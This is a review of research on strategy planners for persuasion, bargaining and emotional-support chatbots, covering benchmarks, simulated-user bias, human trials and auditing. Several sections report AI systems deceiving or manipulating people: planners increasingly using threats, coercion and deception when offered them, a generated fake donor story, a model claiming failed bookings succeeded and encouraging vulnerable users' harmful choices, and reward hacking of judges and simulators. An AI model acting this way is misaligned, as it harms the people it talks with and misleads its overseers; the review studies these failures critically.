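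GDP-Zero stops each simulation partway and asks ChatGPT how willing the donor is to give. NRPA-GD plays every simulated conversation to its end. A success scores 1 minus 0.001 per turn, so succeeding in three turns scores 0.997 and succeeding in five scores 0.995. Once the search has found a success, only a quicker one can improve the score.

The policy is very simple. Each strategy a has one weight w(a), and its probability is

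P(a) = e^w(a) / Σ e^w(b)

where the sum runs over all strategies b. The program plays a conversation by drawing strategies with these probabilities, and remembers the best-scoring sequence so far. After each conversation, it adjusts the weights towards that sequence. For every step in it, the program lowers each weight w(b) by α · P(b), then raises the weight of the strategy at that step by α, which sets how fast the weights change.

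Suppose there are only three strategies, "question", "providing suggestions" and "self-disclosure", each with a weight of 0 and therefore a probability of 1/3. The best conversation so far used a question and then a suggestion. With α at 1, each of these two steps subtracts 1/3 from every weight and adds 1 to the weight of the strategy used in that step. "Question" and "providing suggestions" end at 1/3, and "self-disclosure" at −2/3. The new probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If the next conversation is no better, the program adjusts towards the same sequence again, and the probabilities become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

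These weights are the same for every turn of the conversation, so they can record that questions and suggestions work well for this person, but not that the question should come first. Only the stored best sequence preserves that order.

The search is also *nested*. At level 1, the program plays up to ten conversations and adjusts the weights after each. At level 2, it runs the whole level 1 procedure up to ten times, each time starting from improved weights, which makes up to 100 conversations. It stops early if several rounds bring no improvement. (An appendix describes five rounds per level instead of ten, although the table of settings beside it has ten.)

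### NRPA-GD's results and cost

Wang and colleagues ran NRPA-GD and a 50-simulation version of GDP-Zero with GPT-4o mini, and used an older ChatGPT model to judge the replies against ones written without a search. The table shows how long each method took and how often the judge chose its replies.

| Method | Persuasion: time | Persuasion: preferred | Emotional support: time | Emotional support: preferred |
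|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | 636 s | 58.7% | 431 s | 52.0% |
| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 239 s | 68.6% | 287 s | 63.4% |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 1,039 s | 77.5% | 1,033 s | 74.5% |

The comparison with GDP-Zero is the strongest evidence for the method, because both planners used the same language model and the same judge. Level 1 did better than GDP-Zero in less time on both tasks. Level 2 did better still but took about 17 minutes, far too long for a live chat.

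In complete simulated conversations, both levels succeeded in 100 per cent of emotional support, tutoring and bargaining cases when ChatGPT was the language model. The comparison with DPDP is weaker here because the DPDP scores are identical to those in He and colleagues' paper and apparently do not come from a new run. Tutoring took an average of 1.03 turns at level 2, so nearly every simulated student gave the right translation after one message. That leaves too little room for improvement to compare planners on this task.

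NRPA-GD can also work with a small language model. With Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, it closed at least 98.9 per cent of deals and succeeded with every student, but it could not complete the emotional support task within the turn limit. It also finished lessons faster than with GPT-4o mini, taking 1.08 turns at level 2 rather than 1.76, and better teaching is unlikely to explain the difference.

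With ChatGPT, the bargaining ratio was 0.637 at level 1, much better than DPDP's 0.411, with a deal in every case. This is surprising, because the reward that Wang and colleagues describe has no term for the price. If their bargaining runs used that reward unchanged, the search did not favour holding out for a discount, and the good prices must have come from the language models' behaviour. The level 2 results fit this reading, since conversations ended sooner, in 2.61 turns instead of 3.11, and the ratio fell to 0.516. The ratio also fell slightly at level 2 with Llama 3.1, although it rose by 0.01 with GPT-4o mini.

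Human annotators also compared the two levels, using 50 conversations per task. In persuasion, Wang and colleagues report that the annotators preferred level 2 in 58 to 78 per cent of comparisons, depending on whether the question was about motivation, argument, emotional connection or overall quality. In tutoring, the range was 43 to 58 per cent, and the two levels were nearly equal at identifying students' mistakes. The annotators did not compare NRPA-GD with GDP-Zero or DPDP, so the evidence for its advantage over other planners comes from language models' judgments.

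## How simulated users and judges shape what planners learn

A planner that trains or searches with language models as simulated users and judges learns what works on those models, which may not work on people. For example, a 2018 negotiation bot learned not to compromise because its practice partner usually gave in.

Even a slight preference in the simulated user can lead the planner to use a single strategy. Suppose a simulated donor agrees to give after 60 per cent of credibility appeals and 55 per cent of emotional appeals. The policy with the highest expected reward uses the credibility appeal every time, because variety earns no reward. If real donors have the opposite preference, the planner has learned to use the less effective appeal on all of them.

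### Measuring how narrow a planner's choices are

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, looked for this effect in four planners: PPDPP, TRIP, GDP-Zero and DPDP. They ran each one on bargaining, emotional support and persuasion, using GPT-4.1, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. For comparison, they ran direct prompting, which asks the model for the most suitable strategy, and ProCoT, which has the model reason about the conversation first.

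One of their two measures is Shannon entropy, which describes how evenly a planner spreads its choices:

E = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of choices that go to strategy i. A planner that uses each of four strategies a quarter of the time has an entropy of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it uses one 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.36 bits. If it uses only one, the entropy is 0.

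The other measure is a bias score, B, which Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) devised for emotional support in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* Each time the chosen strategy differs from the reference strategy for that turn, it counts as a win for the chosen strategy over the reference one. The Bradley-Terry model, which ranks competitors from their head-to-head results, then converts the wins into a preference for each strategy, scaled so that the average is 1. B is the standard deviation of these preferences.

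Suppose there are only two strategies, "question" and "providing suggestions". The planner makes a suggestion six times when the reference is a question, and asks a question twice when the reference is a suggestion. The preferences are in the ratio 6 to 2, which scales to 1.5 and 0.5, so B is 0.5. If the planner had made both mistakes equally often, B would be 0.

Kang and colleagues used a human supporter's strategy as the reference. Huang and colleagues describe theirs only as the appropriate strategy in context. People's choices vary, so a mismatch with the reference is not necessarily a mistake.

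The table shows the results with GPT-4.1. A higher bias score or a lower entropy means a narrower planner.

| System | Entropy: bargaining | Entropy: emotional support | Entropy: persuasion | Bias: bargaining | Bias: emotional support | Bias: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1.59 | 1.32 | 2.08 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.02 |
| ProCoT | 3.00 | 1.63 | 3.84 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.89 |
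| PPDPP | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 1.64 | 1.61 | 2.92 |
| TRIP | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 2.51 | 1.80 | 1.51 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.57 | 0.61 | 1.91 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| DPDP | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.94 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.20 |

The most extreme result is in persuasion, where PPDPP's strategy choices had an entropy of 0.26, compared with 2.08 for direct prompting. If these figures are in bits, 2.08 is about what four equally used strategies would produce, while 0.26 means that PPDPP chose a single strategy at least 95 per cent of the time.

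Every planner had lower entropy than direct prompting with all three language models and on all three tasks. PPDPP and TRIP had higher bias scores than direct prompting in all 18 of their results, but GDP-Zero and DPDP, the two planners that use tree search, had lower bias scores in seven of their 18. Those seven include all six of their results in emotional support.

The two measures can also give conflicting results. In emotional support with GPT-4.1, GDP-Zero had by far the lowest entropy of any system and the lowest bias score. It used few strategies, but its departures from the reference were less one-sided.

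The absolute entropy values are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues do not state the unit or the length of their strategy lists. With Qwen, ProCoT's entropy in persuasion was 4.08, more than the ten strategies of PersuasionForGood could produce even if measured in bits. Comparing systems on the same task is safer.

A separate planner does not have to narrow the choice of strategies. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on human emotional support dialogues and had it pick strategies for ChatGPT, the bias score fell from 1.38 to 0.36. That planner learned only by imitating people, whereas PPDPP and TRIP start with imitation and then practise for a reward. The practice stage is therefore the likelier cause of their narrowing, although the two studies used different models.

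### Which model the preference comes from

If one strategy worked best, narrow choices would be reasonable, and planners should settle on much the same strategies whichever language models they practise with. Huang and colleagues tested this by assigning GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen to the roles of system, user and judge in all 27 combinations. They ran each combination with four planners on three tasks, for a total of 324 experiments.

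They compared the strategies used in each pair of experiments with a convergence score, which is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. If one planner uses credibility appeals 80 per cent of the time and emotional appeals 20 per cent, and another does the reverse, their score is still 0.72. It falls to 0.29 only when the split is 95 to 5 in opposite directions.

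Planners trained with different simulated users learned largely different strategies. In bargaining, similarity scores were 0.2 to 0.4 when the user simulator changed, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 when only the system model or the judge changed. In emotional support, changing the user simulator gave scores of 0.1 to 0.3.

The judge's influence is less clear. According to the paper, changing the judge gave scores from 0.4 in persuasion to 0.8 in emotional support, which would mean that the choice of judge matters more in persuasion. But the paper then argues that it matters less there, because judges can easily agree on whether someone has promised a donation.

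The experiment also leaves some doubt about how much of the difference comes from learning. Even an untrained planner would choose different strategies if the user replied differently. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train systems with different simulated users and then test them all with the same simulated users.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this with whole language models instead of small planners. They trained copies of one assistant with the same judges but different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, as in most planner research. Another was a model they had fine-tuned on messages from real users.

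The assistant that practised with the role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant that practised with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. The difference also appeared in a writing study with 283 people, who preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original, untrained assistant in 50.6 per cent of comparisons, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original in 58.1 per cent. A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, so stronger language models may not solve the problem by themselves.

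### Easy and predictable users

One reason for the gap is that language models tend to be agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated and real users in customer-service tasks and described the simulated ones as an "easy mode", because they were polite, volunteered the relevant information and never became really frustrated. Agents succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

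Simulated customers are not always easier, however. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers overestimated success on moderately difficult retail tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones. Success also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, which is more than many of the differences between planners in published comparisons.

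A system can also learn to exploit a simulated user's predictable replies. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports what it calls "user-simulator hacking" in agents that carry out tasks for a user. When the simulator ran at a temperature of 0.1, so that its replies hardly varied, the agent kept earning high training rewards while its real competence declined. At a temperature of 1.0, performance did not decline. PPDPP's simulated user, which runs at temperature zero, may be easy to exploit for the same reason.

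*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a system can learn to win a simulated user's approval instead of completing the task, and proposes training simulators to behave more like people.

### Whether varied personas help

Zhang and colleagues instead train their planner, TRIP, with many kinds of simulated user. GPT-4 wrote the user descriptions by combining five personality traits with four decision-making styles. The researchers also gave these users a list of ways to resist, such as doubting the charity, stalling or pleading hardship. In the persuasion task, they prompt the simulated donor to say whether it would like to give, so the same model both generates the replies to the appeal and determines whether it worked.

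In tests with 300 simulated people, TRIP obtained a donation in 55.3 per cent of conversations and PPDPP in 32.3 per cent. A version of TRIP that still inferred what the user wanted but was trained with only one simulator reached 44.0 per cent, so training with varied users seems to have helped. Zhang and colleagues also found that PPDPP got worse at bargaining after about 600 training conversations with its single simulated user, which is consistent with overfitting to that user.

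To check their simulators, the researchers had annotators compare the simulators' replies with those of ten real users. For single replies, the annotators judged the simulator more natural in 45 per cent of comparisons and the real user more natural in 18 per cent. But a simulator can write natural replies and still accept arguments that would not persuade a person.

Tailoring can also involve lying. In one test conversation, a simulated donor with a neurotic personality refused to donate because they had their own children to support. TRIP's planner chose "personal story", and the generator produced a message in the voice of a parent who had already given $100. Zhang and colleagues present this as a successful adaptation to the user.

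Huang and colleagues tested whether personas like TRIP's would reduce the bias score, but the score rose in all 36 combinations of planner, task and language model, by 0.28 on average. The largest increase was 0.97, for GDP-Zero in emotional support with GPT-4.1. TRIP's scores in the table above include personas, which are part of its design, but even without them TRIP was more biased than direct prompting in all nine of its results.

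The paper's text concludes that personas often made the bias worse, but its table caption reports no statistically significant difference. All 36 results were increases, which would be very unlikely by chance if they were independent, but they share models and tasks. The evidence rules out personas as a remedy for these planners but does not establish that personas do harm.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a persona makes a simulated user easier to exploit, because a donor with a "logical" persona may give in to every credibility appeal. That could explain why a planner succeeds with more types of user. It does not fully explain why the planner's choices narrow, since using a different appeal for each persona would make them more varied overall.

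Suh and colleagues did see some benefit from personas. On a benchmark built from real requests, the assistant trained with persona-based users beat the untrained one in 61.3 per cent of comparisons, compared with 55.4 per cent for basic role-play and 68.4 per cent for the simulator fine-tuned on human messages. Personas may therefore make training more useful without making the simulated users sufficiently humanlike.

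### When the judge is wrong

The judge model can also mislead a planner. When DPDP searched on every turn, it reached a nearly perfect success rate in emotional support, but the conversations lasted only 2.13 turns on average. He et al. acknowledge that the judge misread the patients' state and ended the support too early, and say that PPDPP has a similar problem.

The judge's verdicts also supply the reward, so a wrong verdict affects training as well as the final scores. Suppose a patient who fears losing their job thanks the therapist for a reassuring remark, and the judge decides that the problem is solved. The planner gets full credit for the reassurance, and the conversation ends before the therapist can ask a question that could reveal the patient is also in debt.

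A better judge may only delay this kind of problem. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using rewards from a model that had learned the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward rose throughout training, but the counsellor's score on a separate mental health benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent.

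The same pattern appeared when the counsellor practised in longer conversations with a simulated patient. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the bad habits helped only briefly, because the counsellor then developed mostly new ones. Training worked better when another language model looked for new habits during training and the program penalised them. The counsellor trained this way had a final benchmark score of 3.80.

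Baldo and colleagues changed the weights of the model that writes the replies. A planner trained with a frozen generator could not learn to start every sentence with "Okay", but it could overuse a strategy that its judge favours. Such overuse, for example choosing reassurance in 19 turns out of 20, is also easier to notice than an unknown habit in the wording.

### Threats, shaming and deception on the list

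A planner that exploits compliant users might also learn to mistreat them. To find out, Huang and colleagues added harmful tactics to the ordinary strategy lists:

| Task | Added tactics |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | threats, aggressive demands, subjective criticism |
| Emotional support | minimising the problem, interrupting, confronting, giving orders |
| Persuasion | excessive requests, coercion, shaming, deception |

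Two of the planners, trained for ten rounds with GPT-4.1 as the language model, used the harmful tactics more and more often, and their measured success rose too. The paper shows these trends in a graph but does not give the rates in its text. It reports that bargaining planners that relied heavily on threats closed more deals than those that mostly used acceptable strategies, and that in emotional support, giving orders and minimising the problem were associated with higher success.

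In one printed conversation, the buyer wants a sofa and loveseat, and the seller first lowers the price to $550. The buyer calls the style bulky and dated, warns that the seller may have to pay movers if the furniture doesn't sell, and finally offers "$420 right now or no deal." The seller accepts, despite having said earlier that they would prefer at least $500. Huang and colleagues attribute the seller's acceptance to GPT's tendency to comply.

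The "threats" in this conversation are fairly mild, and many people would regard a final offer as normal haggling. A line labeled "inform" may be more deceptive. In it, the buyer claims that similar sets have recently sold for about $430, with no sign of where the figure comes from. Removing threats from the list would not prevent such a claim.

The experiment shows that the reward did not steer these planners away from harmful tactics. It does not show that planners invent such tactics, because the researchers put them on the list and prompted the generator to carry them out. Training tends to raise success anyway, so the simultaneous rise in success and use of the tactics does not prove that the tactics caused the improvement. A run with the original list would have provided a clearer comparison. The tactics worked on simulated people, who may tolerate treatment that would make a real seller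 or donor end the conversation.

In an earlier experiment, a model learned to manipulate users without being given a list of tactics. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model to get positive feedback from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded when users could not see the error. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because those users rewarded it for agreeing. The researchers had designed the simulated users to give such feedback. Their training changed the model that wrote the replies, whereas training a planner can change only which strategies it selects.

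Williams and colleagues also found that a model can learn to manipulate users even when few of them reward it. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A planner such as TRIP, which infers each user's state of mind before choosing a strategy, would have the kind of information needed for similar targeting. An average over all its conversations could easily hide this targeting.

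## Whether strategy planning works on real people

In many human evaluations of these systems, people only read conversations. The annotators in the study by Nozue and colleagues, for example, read finished conversations and complained about repeated phrases. Few researchers have had people talk to a planner, and those who did mostly used small samples and older language models.

### GDP-Zero's trial with crowdworkers

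Yu and colleagues had crowdworkers in the United States chat with charity chatbots and then fill in a survey. All three chatbots wrote their sentences with the 2023 version of ChatGPT. GDP-Zero ran ten simulations before each reply, so people waited about 35 seconds. RAP, an older system, followed fixed rules designed by experts. The third chatbot did no searching, but ChatGPT still picked a strategy from GDP-Zero's list before writing each line. The trial therefore measures what search adds to a simple choice of strategy, and it included no chatbot that worked without strategies.

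| Average rating | GDP-Zero (40 people) | ChatGPT (35) | RAP (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing, 1 to 5 | 4.38 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Increased my intention to donate, 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 3.77 | 4.08 |
| Manipulative, 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.96 | 2.64 |
| Probability of donating, 0 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Yu and colleagues mark GDP-Zero's first three ratings as significant at the 1 per cent level, but their table does not name the test or the comparison system. An ordinary t-test on the printed averages and spreads gives weaker results. Against ChatGPT, the p-value is about 0.006 for intention to donate, 0.04 for manipulativeness and 0.08 for convincingness. Against RAP, none of the three differences is significant.

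The difference in donation probability is not marked as significant. People's answers varied so much that a trial would need about 630 people per chatbot to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.06. Donation probability also comes from the survey and does not measure actual donations.

The results exclude nearly half of the 216 respondents. Seventy-four did not finish the survey, and Yu and colleagues removed another 31 who failed a check question or wrote fewer than three different sentences. They do not report how many of the excluded people used each chatbot. If the long waits made impatient people quit GDP-Zero, the 40 who remained may have been unusually well disposed towards it.

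GDP-Zero's lower manipulativeness rating may reflect better timing. It asked for a donation less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often in the next five, so it may have seemed less pushy. Its strategy list contained no threats, shaming or other openly coercive moves, so the trial cannot show whether the planner would use them if they were available.

Perceived manipulation is also not the same as actual manipulation. Someone who believes a chatbot's claim to be "passionate about" a charity has no reason to rate the chatbot as manipulative, and a successful deception could even lower the rating.

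### Older planners retested with volunteers

Yang and colleagues compared METRO, which extracts its strategies from transcripts, with seven other systems, using both simulated users and people. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, generated the systems' replies. They tested each system with 200 simulated users per task. Five volunteers from the researchers' own group and their academic colleagues each had 12 conversations with every system. The percentages are consistent with about 60 human conversations per system on each task.

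| System | Donations: simulated | Donations: people | Deals: simulated | Deals: people | Price ratio: simulated | Price ratio: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 62.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 28.3% | 0.154 | 0.285 |
| Proactive | 66.0% | 40.0% | 17.0% | 28.3% | 0.116 | 0.198 |
| ProCoT | 68.0% | 53.3% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 0.186 | 0.282 |
| ICL-AIF | 61.5% | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 0.231 | 0.348 |
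| GDP-Zero | 66.0% | 60.0% | 49.5% | 45.0% | 0.125 | 0.377 |
| PPDPP | 73.0% | 63.3% | 25.0% | 38.3% | 0.150 | 0.215 |
| PRINCIPLES | 77.0% | 60.0% | 48.5% | 46.7% | 0.149 | 0.389 |
| METRO | 78.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 48.3% | 0.189 | 0.411 |

PPDPP's trained planner closed fewer deals than the reasoning prompt ProCoT when bargaining with simulated sellers, but more when bargaining with people. Both differences could be due to chance. With simulated sellers, PPDPP closed 50 deals out of 200 and ProCoT closed 63. With people, PPDPP closed about 23 out of 60 (38.3 per cent) and ProCoT about 20 (33.3 per cent).

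The strongest evidence for planning comes from the charity task. PPDPP led plain prompting by 11 points with simulated donors and by 30 points with people, who donated in about 38 of 60 conversations with PPDPP and 20 of 60 with plain prompting. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance with 60 separate people, but the same five volunteers took part repeatedly. Each volunteer heard about 96 appeals for the same charity across the eight systems. They had also received background from research papers on the two tasks, so they were hardly typical donors.

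The prices are harder to interpret because the volunteers had nothing real to sell and may have lowered their prices more easily than an owner would. Dividing each ratio by the share of deals closed shows that GDP-Zero's completed deals averaged 0.25 with simulated sellers and 0.84 with people. Even plain prompting averaged the buyer's full target price in the deals it closed with people.

### Persuading residents to leave a wildfire

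In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to persuade people to evacuate from a fire. Their training data came from an earlier simulation in which human operators talked to residents of a small town. Experimenters played the residents by selecting recorded lines. The residents included Bob, who did not want to stop working; Lindsay, a babysitter worried about leaving without the parents' approval; and Ross, a driver stranded with elderly passengers.

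DiPS chooses among five broad styles of persuasion, each built from the dialogues with one resident. A style consists of an addition to the generator's prompt and a store of example replies. At every turn, a trained component called a critic estimates how likely each style is to lead to evacuation, and the system uses the highest-scoring one:

zₜ = arg max over z of Q(hₜ, z)

Here hₜ is the recent conversation, z is a style and Q is the critic's estimate. The critic learned from recorded conversations, with a reward of 1 on the last turn if the resident agreed to leave and 0 otherwise.

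The training method, implicit Q-learning, is designed to learn from the better recorded choices without estimating the value of choices that nobody made. Suppose two styles appear equally often at similar moments, one with a value of 0.8 and the other with a value of 0.2. Their average is 0.5. If the method weights the higher value nine times as heavily as the lower one, its estimate for those moments is 0.74, much closer to the value of the better choice.

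However, each recorded conversation has only one style label, which depends on the resident. For example, Bob's style was never tried on Lindsay in the recorded conversations, yet the critic has to compare all five styles in every new conversation. The critic may have learned mainly to recognise which of the five residents a new person resembles.

The slides for the researchers' conference talk illustrate the choice with Mary, who refuses to leave without her husband. The critic scores Lindsay's style highest, at 2.44, followed by Ross's at 2.20. These scores are useful only for ranking the styles, since accurate estimates could not exceed the maximum reward of 1. The generator then reassures Mary and promises to send a unit to find her husband.

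Zhang, Das and colleagues compared DiPS with a plain prompt and with a retrieval system that drew examples from one pool without choosing a style. GPT-4o mini wrote the operator's lines and, in the first simulation, the resident's. In the human test, participants played a resident, talked to all three systems in random order and reported whether each had convinced them. The percentages below are averages across characters.

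| Test | Plain prompt | Retrieval | DiPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation | 81% | 78% | 63% |
| People playing residents | 74% | 68% | 79% |
| People, total convinced | 42 of 54 | 35 of 54 | 44 of 54 |
| Revised simulation | 88% | 78% | 92% |

DiPS ranked last with simulated residents but first with people. The slides' explanation for this reversal is that the simulated residents were unrealistic, which is plausible because the operator prompts were the same in both tests. But each score in the first simulation is based on only 27 conversations, and DiPS convinced only two more people than the plain prompt. Its five-point lead in the averages comes partly from weighting all characters equally, although some had two or three conversations and one had 15.

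After the human test, the researchers gave the simulated residents firmer conditions for leaving. Ross, for instance, would no longer agree to leave without a definite transport plan. They also gave DiPS fuller descriptions of its styles, including residents' likely concerns, so the improvement to 92 per cent cannot be credited to the simulator alone. Because they revised the simulator after seeing the human results, its agreement with those results is weak evidence that it is realistic.

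The revised simulation suggests that the choice of style matters. Choosing a style at random each turn succeeded in 78 per cent of cases, and keeping an unsuitable style throughout succeeded in 51 per cent. DiPS succeeded in 92 per cent of cases, but in only 80 per cent when it did not pass the description of its chosen style to the generator.

For the four characters that can be compared, human operators in the earlier simulation convinced 89 per cent of residents, while the three automated systems together convinced 72 per cent. The comparison is rough because the earlier residents answered with recorded lines, while the new participants could improvise. When participants made unexpected demands, the automated systems' success rates fell from 77–84 per cent to 47–60 per cent.

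The gap between human operators and automated systems was largest with Ross, whom the humans convinced 93 per cent of the time and the automated systems 50 per cent. In one conversation, a human operator offered to send a van and Ross agreed within seven turns. An automated operator told Ross that no vehicle was available, and the conversation failed after 15 turns. A firmer promise might have worked, but the text-only test had no van to send. The promise to find Mary's husband could likewise be honest if the system were connected to a real dispatcher, but it would be a dangerous lie without that connection, even though the chosen style was the same.

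### Which strategies go with donations

A planner can help only if the choice of strategy affects the outcome. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, looked for such effects in the full PersuasionForGood dataset. Three open language models labelled all 10,600 persuader turns with 41 strategies in 11 categories. The researchers then tested how well the categories present in a conversation predicted whether it ended in a donation, using a measure called pseudo R²:

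R² = 1 − log L(strategies) / log L(no predictors)

L is the probability that a model gives to the outcomes that occurred. With the strategy categories alone, R² was about 0.015. Since 53.6 per cent of the conversations led to a donation, a model that uses only this rate gives the true outcome a geometric mean probability of 0.501. Including the strategy categories raises this only to 0.507. Adding the other person's expressed sentiment and interest raised R² to 0.082.

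Guilt induction and reciprocity stood out among the individual strategies. People donated in 32.7 per cent of the 104 conversations with guilt induction, compared with 56.0 per cent of the rest. The gap was similar under each of the three labelling models' labels, although all three agreed on only 16 of the conversations that contained guilt. People donated in 72.2 per cent of conversations with reciprocity, such as an offer to match the donation, compared with 52.2 per cent of those without it.

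These are correlations, and persuaders may have tried guilt because the other person was already refusing. The timing fits that explanation, since the donation rate was 45.9 per cent when guilt first appeared early in the conversation and 15.6 per cent when it appeared late. The result for reciprocity may be biased in the opposite direction if persuaders save it for people who already seem willing. Guilt still predicted fewer donations after Petrova and colleagues accounted for sentiment and interest, but what the persuader says can affect both.

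The low R² does not rule out a benefit from planning. Persuaders used an average of 4.4 strategies per conversation, but the analysis recorded only which categories appeared, not their order or timing, which a planner controls. Labelling errors would also hide some of the effect. Threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity made up 0.2 per cent of turns, so the data provide almost no evidence about coercive tactics.

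### Experiments with newer models

Assigning strategies at random avoids reverse causation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did this with eight rhetorical strategies but measured attitudes, not actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed a real petition. Its second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants in Britain and used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1.

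Each of eight approaches was tested on about 1,000 people, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Every approach increased signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Letting the model choose and combine the other seven strategies as it went along worked best. It beat the best single strategy, helping people plan when and how to act, by only 2.5 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

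Giving facts about the issue had the smallest effect on signing, although it was the most effective approach for changing attitudes. It still increased signing by about two-thirds as much as the adaptive approach did, so a system limited to facts might keep much of its persuasive power. In all eight persuasive conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and informed participants afterwards.

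This is strong evidence about strategies, but the experiment had no separate planner. No published study appears to have tested a trained planner or tree search on people with a frontier model from 2026. The closest is a negotiation experiment in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) with GPT-5, a 2025 model. Business students played the sellers of a property, and GPT-5 played the buyer. In randomly chosen sessions, GPT-5 also had one module that tracked the seller's likely preferences and another that set goals and tactics for each round.

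GPT-5 took on average 60.3 per cent of the available gain in the 68 sessions of the main analysis. The added modules raised its share, but not significantly (p = 0.21). With 34 sessions per version, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The modules were also prompts with no fixed list of strategies, so the result does not rule out a benefit from a trained planner.

Zhu and colleagues found that the modules helped some models much more than others in a job-offer negotiation between copies of the same model. The modules raised the joint gain from 80.0 to 90.3 per cent of the maximum for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 96.0 to 97.0 per cent for GPT-5. Even without the modules, GPT-5 did better than the average pair of students, who reached 87.4 per cent.

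## What a record of chosen strategies shows an auditor

A planner is supposed to make a dialogue system easier to inspect as well as improve its results. At every turn, the system can save the conversation so far, the chosen strategy and the sentence that followed. An outside researcher or regulator could then review these records.

The recorded strategy is one of the inputs to the generator, so it is part of what caused the sentence. A model's own explanation of its behaviour may not reflect what caused that behaviour. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gave elaborate reasons for naming a crime suspect, although measurements showed that it had chosen the suspect by race. A strategy label records the planner's instruction to the generator, but not why the planner chose it.

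### Counting, tracking and replaying

Labels make tactics easy to count. In the furniture negotiation that Huang and colleagues print, four of the buyer's eight turns carry a tactic that the researchers had added to the list: two threats, one subjective criticism and one aggressive demand. A program could make the same count over a million conversations using only the labels.

An auditor could also repeat the count of chosen strategies during training, as Huang and colleagues did to track the harmful tactics. A developer who watched only the rising success rates would have missed them.

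An auditor can also replay a turn by changing only the label and running the generator again on the same conversation. Suppose a buyer's sentence generated under the label "inform" contains a doubtful claim. If the claim still appears under "propose a counter price", the label probably did not cause it. A replay requires the same version of the language model, which a commercial provider may have withdrawn. It also can't show how the real seller would have answered the new sentence.

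A record of chosen strategies helps an auditor only if people can understand its labels, which rules out planners that output unnamed vectors. Even with readable labels, an auditor has to check whether the list of strategies includes the tactic in question, whether each sentence carries out its labeled strategy and nothing more, and whether a series of strategies with harmless labels can add up to manipulation.

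### Does the list name the tactic?

The log labels the furniture buyer's claim about recent sales near $430 as "inform", whether those sales took place or the generator made the figure up. Real sales would give the seller a good reason to lower the price, while an invented figure would be a lie that the seller can't easily check. The total number of "inform" turns would also be the same in both cases.

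The generator's full prompt would be more useful here than the label. If the prompt included a list of recent sales, the auditor could check the list for the $430. If it included only the item description, a target price and the conversation, as in the system by Deng and colleagues, the figure almost certainly had no source.

A more detailed list of strategies would help an auditor only if the planner chose the incriminating label. Huang and colleagues included "deception" in their list of persuasion strategies, so the log would show when the planner chose it. Any responsible developer would delete that strategy before releasing the system. The planner could then no longer choose deception, but the generator could still write a lie, and the log would show only an acceptable strategy for that turn.

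Labels can also make a turn look worse than it was. Some readers would call the warning about movers an argument, because the buyer has no control over what they cost, but in a count of threats it counts the same as the final ultimatum.

### Does the sentence carry out the label and nothing more?

Before their experiment with harmful tactics, Huang and colleagues checked how often the language model carried out the tactics they had added. On 100 samples per task, it did so 85.68 per cent of the time in bargaining, 81.27 per cent in emotional support and 84.48 per cent in persuasion. (One verdict per sample would have given whole percentages, so they probably judged several turns in each.) The model therefore failed to carry out roughly one instruction in six.

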